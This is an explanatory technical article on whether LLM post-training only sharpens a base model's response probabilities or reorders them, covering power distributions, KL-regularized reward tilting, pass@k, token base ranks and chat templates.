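# Post-training behaviors that reorder a base model's likelihoods instead of sharpening them

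## Base models, post-training and sharpening

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text so that its probabilities match how that text continues as closely as possible. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that works through a mathematics problem at length.

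Researchers disagree about how post-training changes a base model's response probabilities. It might only sharpen them, making responses that were already likely even more likely and the rest less likely. Or it might reorder them, so that one response becomes more likely than another that the base model ranked higher for the same prompt.

### The probability of a response

A response is one complete output string, including the end-of-text token with which the model stops. A model never computes the probability of such a string in one step. It computes one next-token probability at a time, and the product of these is the probability of the whole, as Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, set out:

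p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, and y_T is the end-of-text token. The probability of a response therefore includes the probability of stopping where it ends. "Paris." followed by a stop and "Paris." followed by another quiz question are different responses, and a model can give "Paris." a high probability and still be unlikely to stop after it.

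Products of this kind shrink fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the factors, which gives the same response a log-probability of about −139. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, accumulate logarithms token by token for this reason. Taking logarithms preserves the ranking of responses, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does. Since no factor exceeds one, each added token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so any particular long response is very improbable even when every word in it is unsurprising.

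Most questions about assistants concern a behavior, meaning a set of responses that share a property, such as all refusals. The mass of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of its responses. One behavior can have more mass than another even when each of its responses is less probable. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues observe that a correct answer may be more probable than any single wrong answer while the model still usually samples a wrong one, because the wrong answers have a higher total probability.

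### Temperature and the power distribution

The usual way to make a model's output less random is to lower the temperature, τ. At each position, the sampler raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 1/2, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

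The power distribution applies the same operation to whole responses. It raises the base model's probability for each complete response to an exponent α above 1 and divides by a constant:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z_α(x)

The constant Z_α(x) is the sum of p(y | x)^α over every possible response. If one response is twice as probable as another under the base model, it is sixteen times as probable at α = 4.

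Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that temperature and the power distribution differ, because temperature rescales probabilities at every token while the power distribution rescales them once, over complete responses. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give a two-token example in which the base model picks one opening 40 percent of the time, and that opening's two continuations are equally likely. The opening's probability falls to 31 percent at temperature one half and to 21 percent under the power distribution with α = 2.

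Nobody can compute Z_α(x) for a real model, since the sum runs over every string the model could generate. Researchers therefore have to approximate sampling from the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers do not do this well with a realistic amount of compute, because they mostly keep the candidates with the highest likelihood and discard the rest, whatever the value of α. An experiment with such a sampler tests a rough form of sharpening.

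Some papers use "sharpening" in a broad sense. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) apply it to any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a score that the model computes for its own output. They mostly study log-probability as the score, but their definition also allows the model's own judgment of its answers, which could rank a less probable answer higher. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the word even more loosely, for training that amplifies a few rewarded behaviors and narrows the range of tasks a model can solve given many attempts. Studying changes in ranking requires the strict sense, in which sharpening moves a model from its base distribution over whole responses toward a power of that distribution.

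### How developers post-train a model

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, developers collect pairs of prompts and responses and continue training the model on them with next-token prediction. This raises the probability of the example responses regardless of how the base model ranked them.

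Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of several responses they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) counts RLHF among the earliest and most influential uses of reinforcement learning in post-training. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Imitation and preference training together make up alignment tuning, the source of instruction following, refusals, persona and style.

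Reasoning RL replaces human judgment with a program. The model writes many solutions to a problem whose answer is known, and a checker gives each a reward of one or zero, by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the code against tests. The algorithm then makes the successful samples more likely and the failures less likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that methods of this family learn only from samples that the current model produces. The reward doesn't depend on how likely a response was under the base model, but a response that the model almost never writes will almost never earn a reward. This is much of the reason for suspecting that reasoning RL stays close to the responses that were already likely under the base model.

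In practice, developers apply several kinds of post-training in sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the openly released Olmo 3 models at 7 billion parameters. They include a reasoning model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and six others for which the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Yue and colleagues start from base models in mathematics but from instruction-tuned models in code, and Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, start from instruction-tuned models throughout. If further training only sharpens an instruction-tuned model, the reordering may have happened in an earlier stage that the comparison leaves out.

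### Base rank and pass@k

Two measurements recur in this literature, and neither observes the ranking of whole responses directly.

Base rank is the position of a token in the base model's list of next tokens, sorted from most to least probable. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* to compare aligned models with their base versions. They had the aligned model reply to a query using greedy decoding. For each token in the reply, they gave the base model the query and the reply up to that point, then recorded the token's base rank. They called a position unshifted if its token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

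Sharpening the distribution over whole responses can promote a token that greedy decoding would pass over, so finding that a promoted token ranked below first in the base model does not by itself establish reordering. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to a single response. The second token has base rank two, but it begins the most probable response, and its probability under the power distribution with α = 2 is 57 percent.

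The other measurement, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Researchers estimate it by drawing n responses, counting the c correct ones, and computing the share of k-sized selections that contain a correct response:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten responses of which two are correct, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three contain no correct response, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 0.53. The measure climbs steeply for hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@128 of about 72 percent.

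Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to estimate what a model can solve at all. One known problem is that a faulty mathematical derivation can still produce the right number, so they checked some of the reasoning by hand. Another is that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats measures of this type as the clearest available proxies for diverse reasoning, but acknowledges that they do not prove a model has found strategies outside its base distribution. These measures also don't measure how a model ranks its responses, so a model could reverse the ranking of a thousand responses and keep the same pass@k.

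### The dispute

One view is that post-training mostly makes a model commit to what it already found likely. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reasoning RL and found that the trained versions solved more problems when given few attempts at each, while the base models solved more when given many. They concluded that the base models could already sample the trained models' solutions. The practitioners' book *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same reversal from an experiment that cost about three dollars. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but with 64 attempts the original model solved more distinct problems. The book concludes, "RL sharpens. It does not expand." One short run on one model is thin support for such a general claim, though it agrees with the larger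 study. Karan and Du tested whether sampling from a sharpened base model, without any training, could match reasoning RL, and found that it came close on several benchmarks.

Other researchers argue that training changes which responses a model favors. Mittal and colleagues compare sharpening, which uses the base model's own log-probability as the learning signal, with training on an outside score for the task, and report larger and steadier gains from the outside score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, attribute most of the benefit of reasoning RL to a small number of token choices that the base model would not have made. *KARL* (2026) trains agents to search for information and reports that, after three rounds of training, the model does better with two attempts than the original does with sixteen. It interprets this as evidence of learning beyond sharpening.

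If a trained model produces a response that sixteen samples from its base model missed, that is only weak evidence that training did more than sharpen. When the right response is the single most likely one but has a probability of only 1 percent, sixteen samples from the base model will miss it about 85 percent of the time, while a strongly sharpened model will produce it on the first try. Finding a solution among the base model's samples doesn't establish that training only sharpened, either. It shows that the solution has some probability, but the solution may still rank far below thousands of other responses. Training that raises it above them reorders the likelihoods, even though the base model could already produce it. Much of the debate over whether training creates abilities therefore doesn't address ranking.

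### One prompt, three responses

Given the prompt "How do I open a locked door without the key?", a base model might continue as if the question were the first line of a forum post: "I moved into a new flat last week and the landlord isn't picking up." An assistant would reply that a plastic card will often slide back a simple spring latch, and that a deadbolt needs a locksmith. A more cautious assistant might write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

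A base model readily produces text like the forum post. Lin and colleagues write that untuned models given a bare question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add context around it, or answer it badly. By contrast, they found that alignment tuning raised tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot" from low ranks in the base model.

Of the three behaviors, the forum post probably has the most total probability in the base model, but sharpening could still favor refusal. That probability is spread over an enormous number of different posts, each very improbable, whereas refusals come in a few stock wordings. A short refusal could therefore be more probable than any particular forum post or helpful paragraph, even though refusals as a group are rare. Raising probabilities to a power keeps the order of individual responses, so which behavior sharpening favors depends on the probability the base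 model gave each exact response and on how many responses compete with it.

Sharpening can favor a response just because it is short. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to produce the responses its original version assigned the highest probability, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.5 percent at an early checkpoint to 19.6 percent by the end of training. A variant that used a fixed length and left the end-of-text token out of the probability calculation finished at 60.0 percent. Mittal and colleagues attribute the drop to the high probability of short strings. In the locked door example, sharpening might therefore favor a response that ends after a word or two over any of the three.

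## What a power of the base distribution can and cannot change

Raising every response probability to the same power never changes which of two responses is more probable. The proof is short. With the prompt fixed, write p(y) for p(y | x) and take the logarithm of the power distribution:

log p_α(y) = α log p(y) − log Z_α

Z_α is the same for every response, so subtracting this equation for a response y′ from the equation for y removes it:

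log [p_α(y) / p_α(y′)] = α log [p(y) / p(y′)]

If y is more probable under the base model, the right-hand side is positive for any positive α, and y remains more probable. If the two are equally probable, both sides are zero and the tie remains. As Karan and Du note, an exponent above 1 also widens the ratio between unequal responses. The base model's most probable response therefore remains the most probable however large α becomes.

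### Testing for a single exponent

Order preservation is only part of what the equation requires. A power multiplies every log-probability ratio by the same α, so any two responses with different base probabilities should yield the same exponent:

α = log [q(y) / q(y′)] / log [p(y) / p(y′)]

Here q is the tuned model. Anyone with the weights of both models can calculate this for any responses they choose, because the constant that nobody can compute cancels out.

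Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three responses, A, B and C. The table compares it with three tuned models.

| | Base | Exact power | Order kept, no single α | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Response C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| α implied by A and B | | 2 | 1.32 | −1 |
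| α implied by B and C | | 2 | 2.40 | 1.63 |

The model with probabilities 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 ranks the responses as the base model does, but no power of the base distribution produces it. Training lowered C relative to A and B much more than it raised A relative to B. Comparing only A with C would hide this, because that pair implies an exponent of 1.98, which could be mistaken for an exponent of 2. In the reordered model, A and B have swapped places, so the exponent implied by that pair is negative.

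With many responses, it is easier to plot each one's tuned log-probability against its base log-probability. If the tuned distribution is a power of the base distribution, the points lie on a straight line with slope α. If tuning preserves the order but no single exponent fits, the points still rise from left to right but don't lie on one line. If tuning reorders the responses, at least one point is lower than another to its left.

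No real training run will pass the test exactly. Among thousands of responses with nearly equal base probabilities, almost any change to the weights will reverse the order of a few pairs, and these reversals mean little. A reversal is better evidence that training did something other than sharpen when the base model gave the two responses very different probabilities.

### Which responses gain probability

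A response can keep its rank under sharpening and still become less likely. Its probability rises only if p(y)^α / Z_α exceeds p(y). Dividing by p(y) and multiplying by Z_α turns this into

p(y)^(α−1) > Σ p(y′)^α

where the sum runs over all responses, including y. At α = 2, the right-hand side is the chance that two independently sampled responses to the same prompt are identical, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call the collision probability. For the base model in the table it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Only A exceeds that. B falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although it remains in second place.

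A response gains probability only if its base probability is above a threshold. This threshold rises with α, so a response can gain from mild sharpening and lose from strong sharpening. If three responses have base probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the second rises to 0.42 at α = 2 but falls to 0.38 at α = 4. As α grows without limit, only the most probable response gains.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, analyze sums of this kind with the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

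H_α = log(Σ p(y)^α) / (1 − α)

H_α equals log N for N equally likely responses, and it falls as the probability concentrates on fewer of them. A response gains probability exactly when −log p(y) is less than H_α.

Raising the base distribution to a power above 1 and renormalizing increases the probability of every response above some base probability and decreases that of every response below it. A drop in a response's probability after training is therefore not a sign of reordering. But if training raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another that was more probable under the base model, no such power can account for the change, even if the two responses stay in the same order.

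### Training on a reward

Reward training works differently. In the standard formulation, developers look for the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [q(y) / p(y)] over responses y sampled from q, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

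*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log [q(y) / p(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for q(y) and rescaling gives the optimum:

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. This operation is tilting. For two responses, it follows that

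log [q(y′) / q(y)] = log [p(y′) / p(y)] + [r(y′) − r(y)] / β

Sharpening multiplies the log ratio of two responses' base probabilities by a positive constant, which preserves their order. Tilting adds a reward term to that log ratio, which can change its sign and so reverse the order. A response y′ that is less probable than y under the base model becomes more probable after tilting when its reward exceeds y's by more than β times the difference in their base log-probabilities.

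Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1 in preference training. At β = 0.1, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³. A factor of 22,000 may not reverse the base model's ranking, because the probabilities of complete responses often differ by more. For example, twenty extra tokens with probability one half each make a response about a million times less probable.

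Tilting produces a power only for one family of rewards. Setting p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z equal to p(y)^α / Z_α and taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β(α − 1) log p(y) + constant

For KL-regularized training to produce a power of the base distribution, the reward must be a linear function of the base log-probability with a positive slope. Talwar and colleagues use this reward to train a model directly toward the power distribution, since practical samplers don't reproduce it. If the reward is the log-probability itself and the KL coefficient is β, the exponent is α = 1 + 1/β, as Tomihari and Sato show, so β = 0.5 gives α = 3. A reward that increases nonlinearly with base log-probability preserves the order of the likelihoods but doesn't produce a power. Preference rewards may also partly reflect base likelihood, because annotators tend to favor text that is likely under base models, as Skobelev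 and colleagues note.

### A right-or-wrong reward

In reasoning RL, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. With β = 0.5, tilting by this reward multiplies the probability of each right answer by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. The table compares this with raising the base probabilities to the power α = 2 when the base model's most probable answer is wrong.

| Answer | Base | Power, α = 2 | Tilt, β = 0.5 |
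|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, common | 50% | 68.5% | 15.5% |
| Right, common | 30% | 24.7% | 68.5% |
| Wrong, rare | 15% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Right, rare | 5% | 0.7% | 11.4% |

The power and the tilt both give their top answer a probability of 68.5 percent, but the top answer is wrong under the power and right under the tilt. Measuring how concentrated the output has become would not distinguish them.

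Tilting raises the total share of right answers from 35 to 80 percent. The common right answer becomes more likely than the common wrong one, and the rare right answer becomes more likely than the rare wrong one. The rare right answer is still less likely than the common wrong one, because the base model made it ten times less likely and the reward raises its relative odds by a factor of only 7.4. Reversing that pair would require a β below about 0.43.

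The two right answers keep their base ratio of 6 to 1 because tuning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A power with α = 2 would raise the ratio to 36 to 1. On a plot of tuned against base log-probability, a right-or-wrong reward produces two parallel lines of slope 1, with the line for right answers 1/β above the line for wrong ones.

Tilting doesn't always reorder answers. If the base model had given the right answers 50 and 30 percent and the wrong ones 15 and 5 percent, the same reward would leave all four in order. The tilted distribution still wouldn't be a power of the base distribution, because the two right answers would imply an exponent of 1, while the less likely right answer and the more likely wrong one would imply about 3.9.

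Rewarding success across several attempts also keeps the right answers to a prompt in their base proportions. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that an objective based on pass@k has an optimum of the same form, with a different β for each prompt. If a single sample is right with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which rises with s at a rate of k(1 − s)^(k−1). Dividing β by this rate gives the effective penalty. With k = 4 and a trained success rate of 80 percent, the rate is 0.032, so the reward has about 3 percent of its usual weight against the penalty. The objective therefore changes the model much less on problems it already solves reliably.

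### What the optimum leaves out

As β approaches zero, tilting removes the wrong answers and leaves the right ones in their base proportions, here 86 and 14 percent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this distribution the filtered model and proves that it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that produces only right answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that adjusting the strength of the same kind of tilt can reach any success rate between the base model's and the filtered model's while staying as close as possible to the base model.

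Without the penalty, every distribution that produces only right answers earns the same reward, so the objective does not favor a ratio of 6 to 1 over 600 to 1. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the average reward itself pushes a model toward a few outcomes, and the penalty only resists that push. Mittal and colleagues cite several successful reasoning runs that used no penalty. The tilting formula does not predict the proportions of right answers in such runs.

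A KL penalty doesn't guarantee varied outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the target distribution tends to be concentrated. The target keeps the base model's ratios between these answers, so if one was a million times more probable than another, it still is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its base.

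Preference training can also concentrate the output sharply without sharpening the base model, because the exponent applies to the raters' preferences instead of the base probabilities. Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If 80 percent of raters prefer y to y′, the odds are 4 to 1. Slocum and colleagues calculate that, at β = 0.1, the optimum raises these odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Two responses that were equally probable under the base model would then get probabilities of 99.9999 and 0.0001 percent. If the base model had favored y′ by a thousand to one, the tuned model would favor y by about a thousand to one.

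Sharpening and tilting can also occur together. Mittal and colleagues train toward p(y)^α exp(r(y)/β), which sharpens the base distribution and tilts it by a task reward. Slocum and colleagues reach a similar form by splitting the KL penalty into two terms, one with weight η that rewards varied output and one with weight β that penalizes responses the base model finds improbable. The optimum is p(y)^(β/η) exp(r(y)/η), which is the ordinary tilted distribution raised to the power β/η. It therefore keeps the tilted distribution's ranking, even where that differs from the base model's. A final stage of pure sharpening would likewise preserve any reordering from earlier post-training.

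### How a rare behavior can win

Order preservation applies to single responses, and the mass of a behavior can still change rank under sharpening. When N equally likely responses share a mass m, each has probability m/N, and raising them to the power α gives the behavior a weight of

N × (m/N)^α = m^α / N^(α−1)

before rescaling. Variety counts against a behavior, and the handicap grows with α.

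A base model might refuse a request 1 percent of the time, always in the same words, and divide the other 99 percent evenly among 10,000 answers. At α = 2, the refusal has a weight of 0.01², or 0.0001, and the answers together have a weight of 0.99² / 10,000, or about 0.000098. The refusal then makes up about 50 percent of the output, and at α = 4 it makes up over 99.9 percent. No response has changed rank, because the refusal was already about a hundred times more probable than any single answer.

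Suppose instead that the base model still refuses 1 percent of the time but spreads that probability evenly over 10,000 wordings. Each wording is then less probable than each answer, and at α = 2, refusals fall to about 0.01 percent. A base model's refusal rate therefore doesn't determine whether sharpening would produce refusals.

Something close to the stock refusal occurs in real models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, call such responses low-entropy distractors. They imagine training a model on scientific abstracts, where each paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts but a small share of the examples are instead one of ten bad texts. A perfectly trained model would rank a bad text first unless that share were below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, a bad text would rank first only if the share were above one third. They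 also searched for the exact most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions, and for 70.7 percent of them it was the empty string. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer.

Sharpening can also favor a rare behavior with many forms, if each form is probable enough. Yoshida and colleagues describe a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability one tenth. It produces a flawless story about 0.003 percent of the time. But for any story, the flawless version is more probable than any version with an error. If each word has one possible misspelling, raising the distribution to the power α = 4 cuts the error rate to about 0.015 percent per word, and about 98 percent of stories are flawless.

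The same arithmetic applies to final answers in reasoning, where many solutions can lead to one answer. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three solutions with probability 0.2 each reach one answer and a single solution with probability 0.4 reaches another. At α = 2, sharpening whole responses favors the second answer, while adding up the probabilities for each answer and then sharpening the totals gives the first answer a probability of 69 percent. A majority vote over many samples resembles the second procedure. Wang and colleagues' method sharpens the reasoning mildly and the answer totals more strongly. On all twelve pairings of model and benchmark, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared. Sharpening can therefore change the most common answer, so evidence of reordering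 has to come from the solutions themselves.

### Why token ranks are not enough

Responses that share a first token also form a behavior, so sharpening can raise a lower-ranked first token above a higher-ranked one. Suppose opening A has probability 0.6, spread evenly over 100 continuations, and opening B has probability 0.4 with one continuation. At α = 2, the responses that begin with A have a combined weight of 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036, and the one that begins with B has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the sharpened model begins with B about 98 percent of the time.

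Lowering the temperature to one half, by contrast, would leave A ahead by 0.36 to 0.16. Tomihari and Sato derive the exact difference between the two methods. To convert the odds of A against B under temperature 1/α into their odds under the power distribution, one multiplies by

exp((1 − α)(H_α(A) − H_α(B)))

where H_α(A) is the Rényi entropy of everything that could follow A. In the example, H_α(A) is log 100 and H_α(B) is zero, so the factor at α = 2 is 1/100. It turns odds of 2.25 to 1 in favor of A into odds of about 44 to 1 in favor of B.

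The promoted token can start much lower in the base model's list. In the stock refusal example, if the 10,000 answers begin with 20 different tokens, each with the same share, the refusal's first token has a base rank of 21. Sharpening with α = 2 gives that token a probability of about 50 percent, against 2.5 percent for each of the others. Lin and colleagues would classify it as a shifted token because its base rank is below third, even though sharpening has not changed the order of the full responses.

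Responses can also change order while every token keeps its rank. Suppose opening A has probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations, while opening B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. The response that begins with B ranks first, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. A temperature of one half raises A to 0.69 and leaves its continuations evenly split. Its two responses then get 0.35 each, and the response that begins with B gets 0.31. Slocum and colleagues also note that temperature preserves the order of responses when applied to whole responses, but can change it when applied to each token, as is usual. Lowering a base model's temperature may therefore reorder its responses without any training.

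Token ranks show whether training reordered two responses only when nothing important follows the token, as when a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter and then stops. In longer outputs, the continuations can differ enough in entropy to outweigh almost any gap in probability between two tokens. Showing that training reordered two responses requires the log-probabilities of both complete responses, including the end-of-text token, under the base model and the tuned model.

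### Changing the prompt

Sharpening and tilting change the probabilities of responses to a fixed prompt, while conditioning changes the prompt and keeps the model's weights the same. Given only the locked-door question, a base model may continue with a forum post. If the same question appears in a transcript from a locksmith's helpline, practical advice becomes more likely. Removing the transcript restores the original ranking.

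Even a short addition to the prompt can change which token a model ranks first. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took excerpts from Wikipedia and searched for strings of up to ten tokens that, when placed before an excerpt, would make a chosen token the most likely one to come next. They tested Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. They found such a string at least 97 percent of the time for the token that actually came next in the excerpt, and at least 85 percent of the time for tokens among the 75 most likely. In some cases, four or fewer tokens moved one of the least likely tokens to first place. These results concern single tokens and strings chosen by a search algorithm, so they don't measure what an ordinary instruction does to whole responses. They do show that a fixed model's ranking of outputs depends on the text it is continuing.

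Tilting is mathematically close to conditioning, so the two can be hard to tell apart. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence about which responses are good. Training then approximates the updated distribution. With a right-or-wrong reward and a vanishing KL penalty, this amounts to conditioning the base model on the answer being right. But someone has to supply that evidence through a reward on the finished response, whereas a prompt comes before the response and can affect it only through associations the model learned from text.

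Anyone who claims reordering therefore has to specify the prompt, meaning everything the model reads before the response, including any system message and formatting markers. Suppose that under a base model, a forum post is 5 times as likely as a piece of advice after the bare question, but the advice is 3 times as likely as the post after the helpline transcript. Under a tuned model, the advice is 9 times as likely as the post in both settings. Training has reversed the order after the bare question but only squared the ratio after the transcript, as a power with α = 2 would. Comparing the base model on the bare question with the tuned model on the transcript would also show a reversal, but the added text could account for all of it.

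Yoshida and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, using the same prompts in Alpaca's format for both. The empty string was the most probable response for 70.7 percent of prompts in the base model and 16 percent in Alpaca, so the most probable response must have changed on at least 54.7 percent of prompts. No power of the base distribution can make that change, so fine-tuning reordered whole responses on those prompts. In Guanaco, another fine-tuned version, the empty string was most probable for 7.7 percent of prompts, but Guanaco received the instructions in its own format, so some of the difference from the base model may come from the prompt.

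## Chat formats and instruction following

Alpaca and Guanaco received their instructions in different formats, and most comparisons of assistants with base models involve a similar difference. Developers wrap every message to an assistant in a chat template, a fixed layout in which different markers open the user's and the assistant's turns and another token closes each turn. The assistant's response therefore continues a formatted transcript. If the base model continues only the bare question, comparing the two responses mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

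Giving the base model the same template may not solve this. Some markers are special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries reserved for the template. If such a token never appears in the pretraining text, pretraining only lowers its probability everywhere and doesn't teach the model where it belongs or what follows it. The token that closes the assistant's turn causes the most trouble because it is part of the response. If the base model has never seen it, the base probability of every complete response includes a meaningless factor.

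A model tuned with a chat template can follow instructions worse when the template is removed, since the prompt no longer matches the format it learned. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with a chat template and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following. The tuned model scored 30.9 percent with the template and 16.5 percent without it, slightly below the base model's 18.0 percent. A copy fine-tuned on plain instructions scored 31.4 percent without any template.

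The chat template also makes a tuned model's output less varied. Yun and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, and the outputs were more diverse without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for random news 1,024 times, it wrote about sports, health and politics without the template but mostly about science with it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless strings in the same layout restored only a little variety, and raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. The weights were the same in each comparison, so the loss of diversity comes from conditioning on the template. When an assistant's output is less varied than its base model's, the template may account for part of the difference.

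Some of the remaining difference may not come from sharpening either. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to two changes: alignment tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful text, and it favors longer responses that combine information from several base-model responses. Sharpening tends to favor short responses, so it probably doesn't cause the added length.

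### What a base model does with an instruction

In an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a base model given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". A list of requests is a plausible document. In other cases the model answers and then keeps going. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) asked Llama-2-70b whether forcing people to change their passwords helps with security. It answered that this was a waste of time and money, then wrote and answered a new question about protecting passwords. The first answer was usable, but the model gave too little probability to stopping after it.

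Hewitt and colleagues measured how often base models respond to instructions better than their fine-tuned versions do. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two responses is better, with a correction for length. Llama-2-7B won 2.4 percent of comparisons against a version fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with responses. Equal quality would have given 50 percent. OLMo-7B, an open model from early 2024, won 4.7 percent against its own tuned version.

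Both base models used greedy decoding, the most extreme sharpening of next-token probabilities, and still could not follow most instructions. Sharpening the probabilities of whole responses could give a different result, but probably not a better one at high exponents. Yoshida and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's most probable response to most instructions was the empty string, so strong sharpening would usually replace responses that fail to stop with empty ones.

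### Replaying an assistant's reply

Much of the work on how little alignment tuning changes a model builds on the base-rank measurements by Lin and colleagues. In one example, Llama-2-7b-chat answered "What breed dog is the smallest?", and they measured where each token of the reply ranked among the predictions of its base model, Llama-2-7b, given the question and the reply so far.

Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7 percent of the aligned model's tokens ranked first in the base model, 14.5 percent ranked second or third (marginal), and 7.8 percent ranked lower (shifted). Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7b with Vicuna-7b, and Mistral-7b with Mistral-7b-Instruct. Both tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning. For the three pairs together, the paper gives the shifted share as 5 to 7 percent in one place and 5 to 8 percent in another.

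The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic. Many opened a reply politely ("Hello", "Thank", "Great") or started a list ("Here", "1"). Others introduced a caution ("However") or a closing reminder ("Remember"), and refusal words also shifted often. Tokens that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in the reply about dogs, were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice had an average rank below five under the base model, and by the end of a reply the base model often gave it a probability close to one.

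Part of this late agreement comes from the method, because the replay gives the base model the assistant's opening before it ranks the later tokens. Its agreement on "Chihuahua" therefore shows only that it would name that breed in a text already answering the question. If it had been generating text on its own, it might have diverged at the first shifted token and never produced the sentence.

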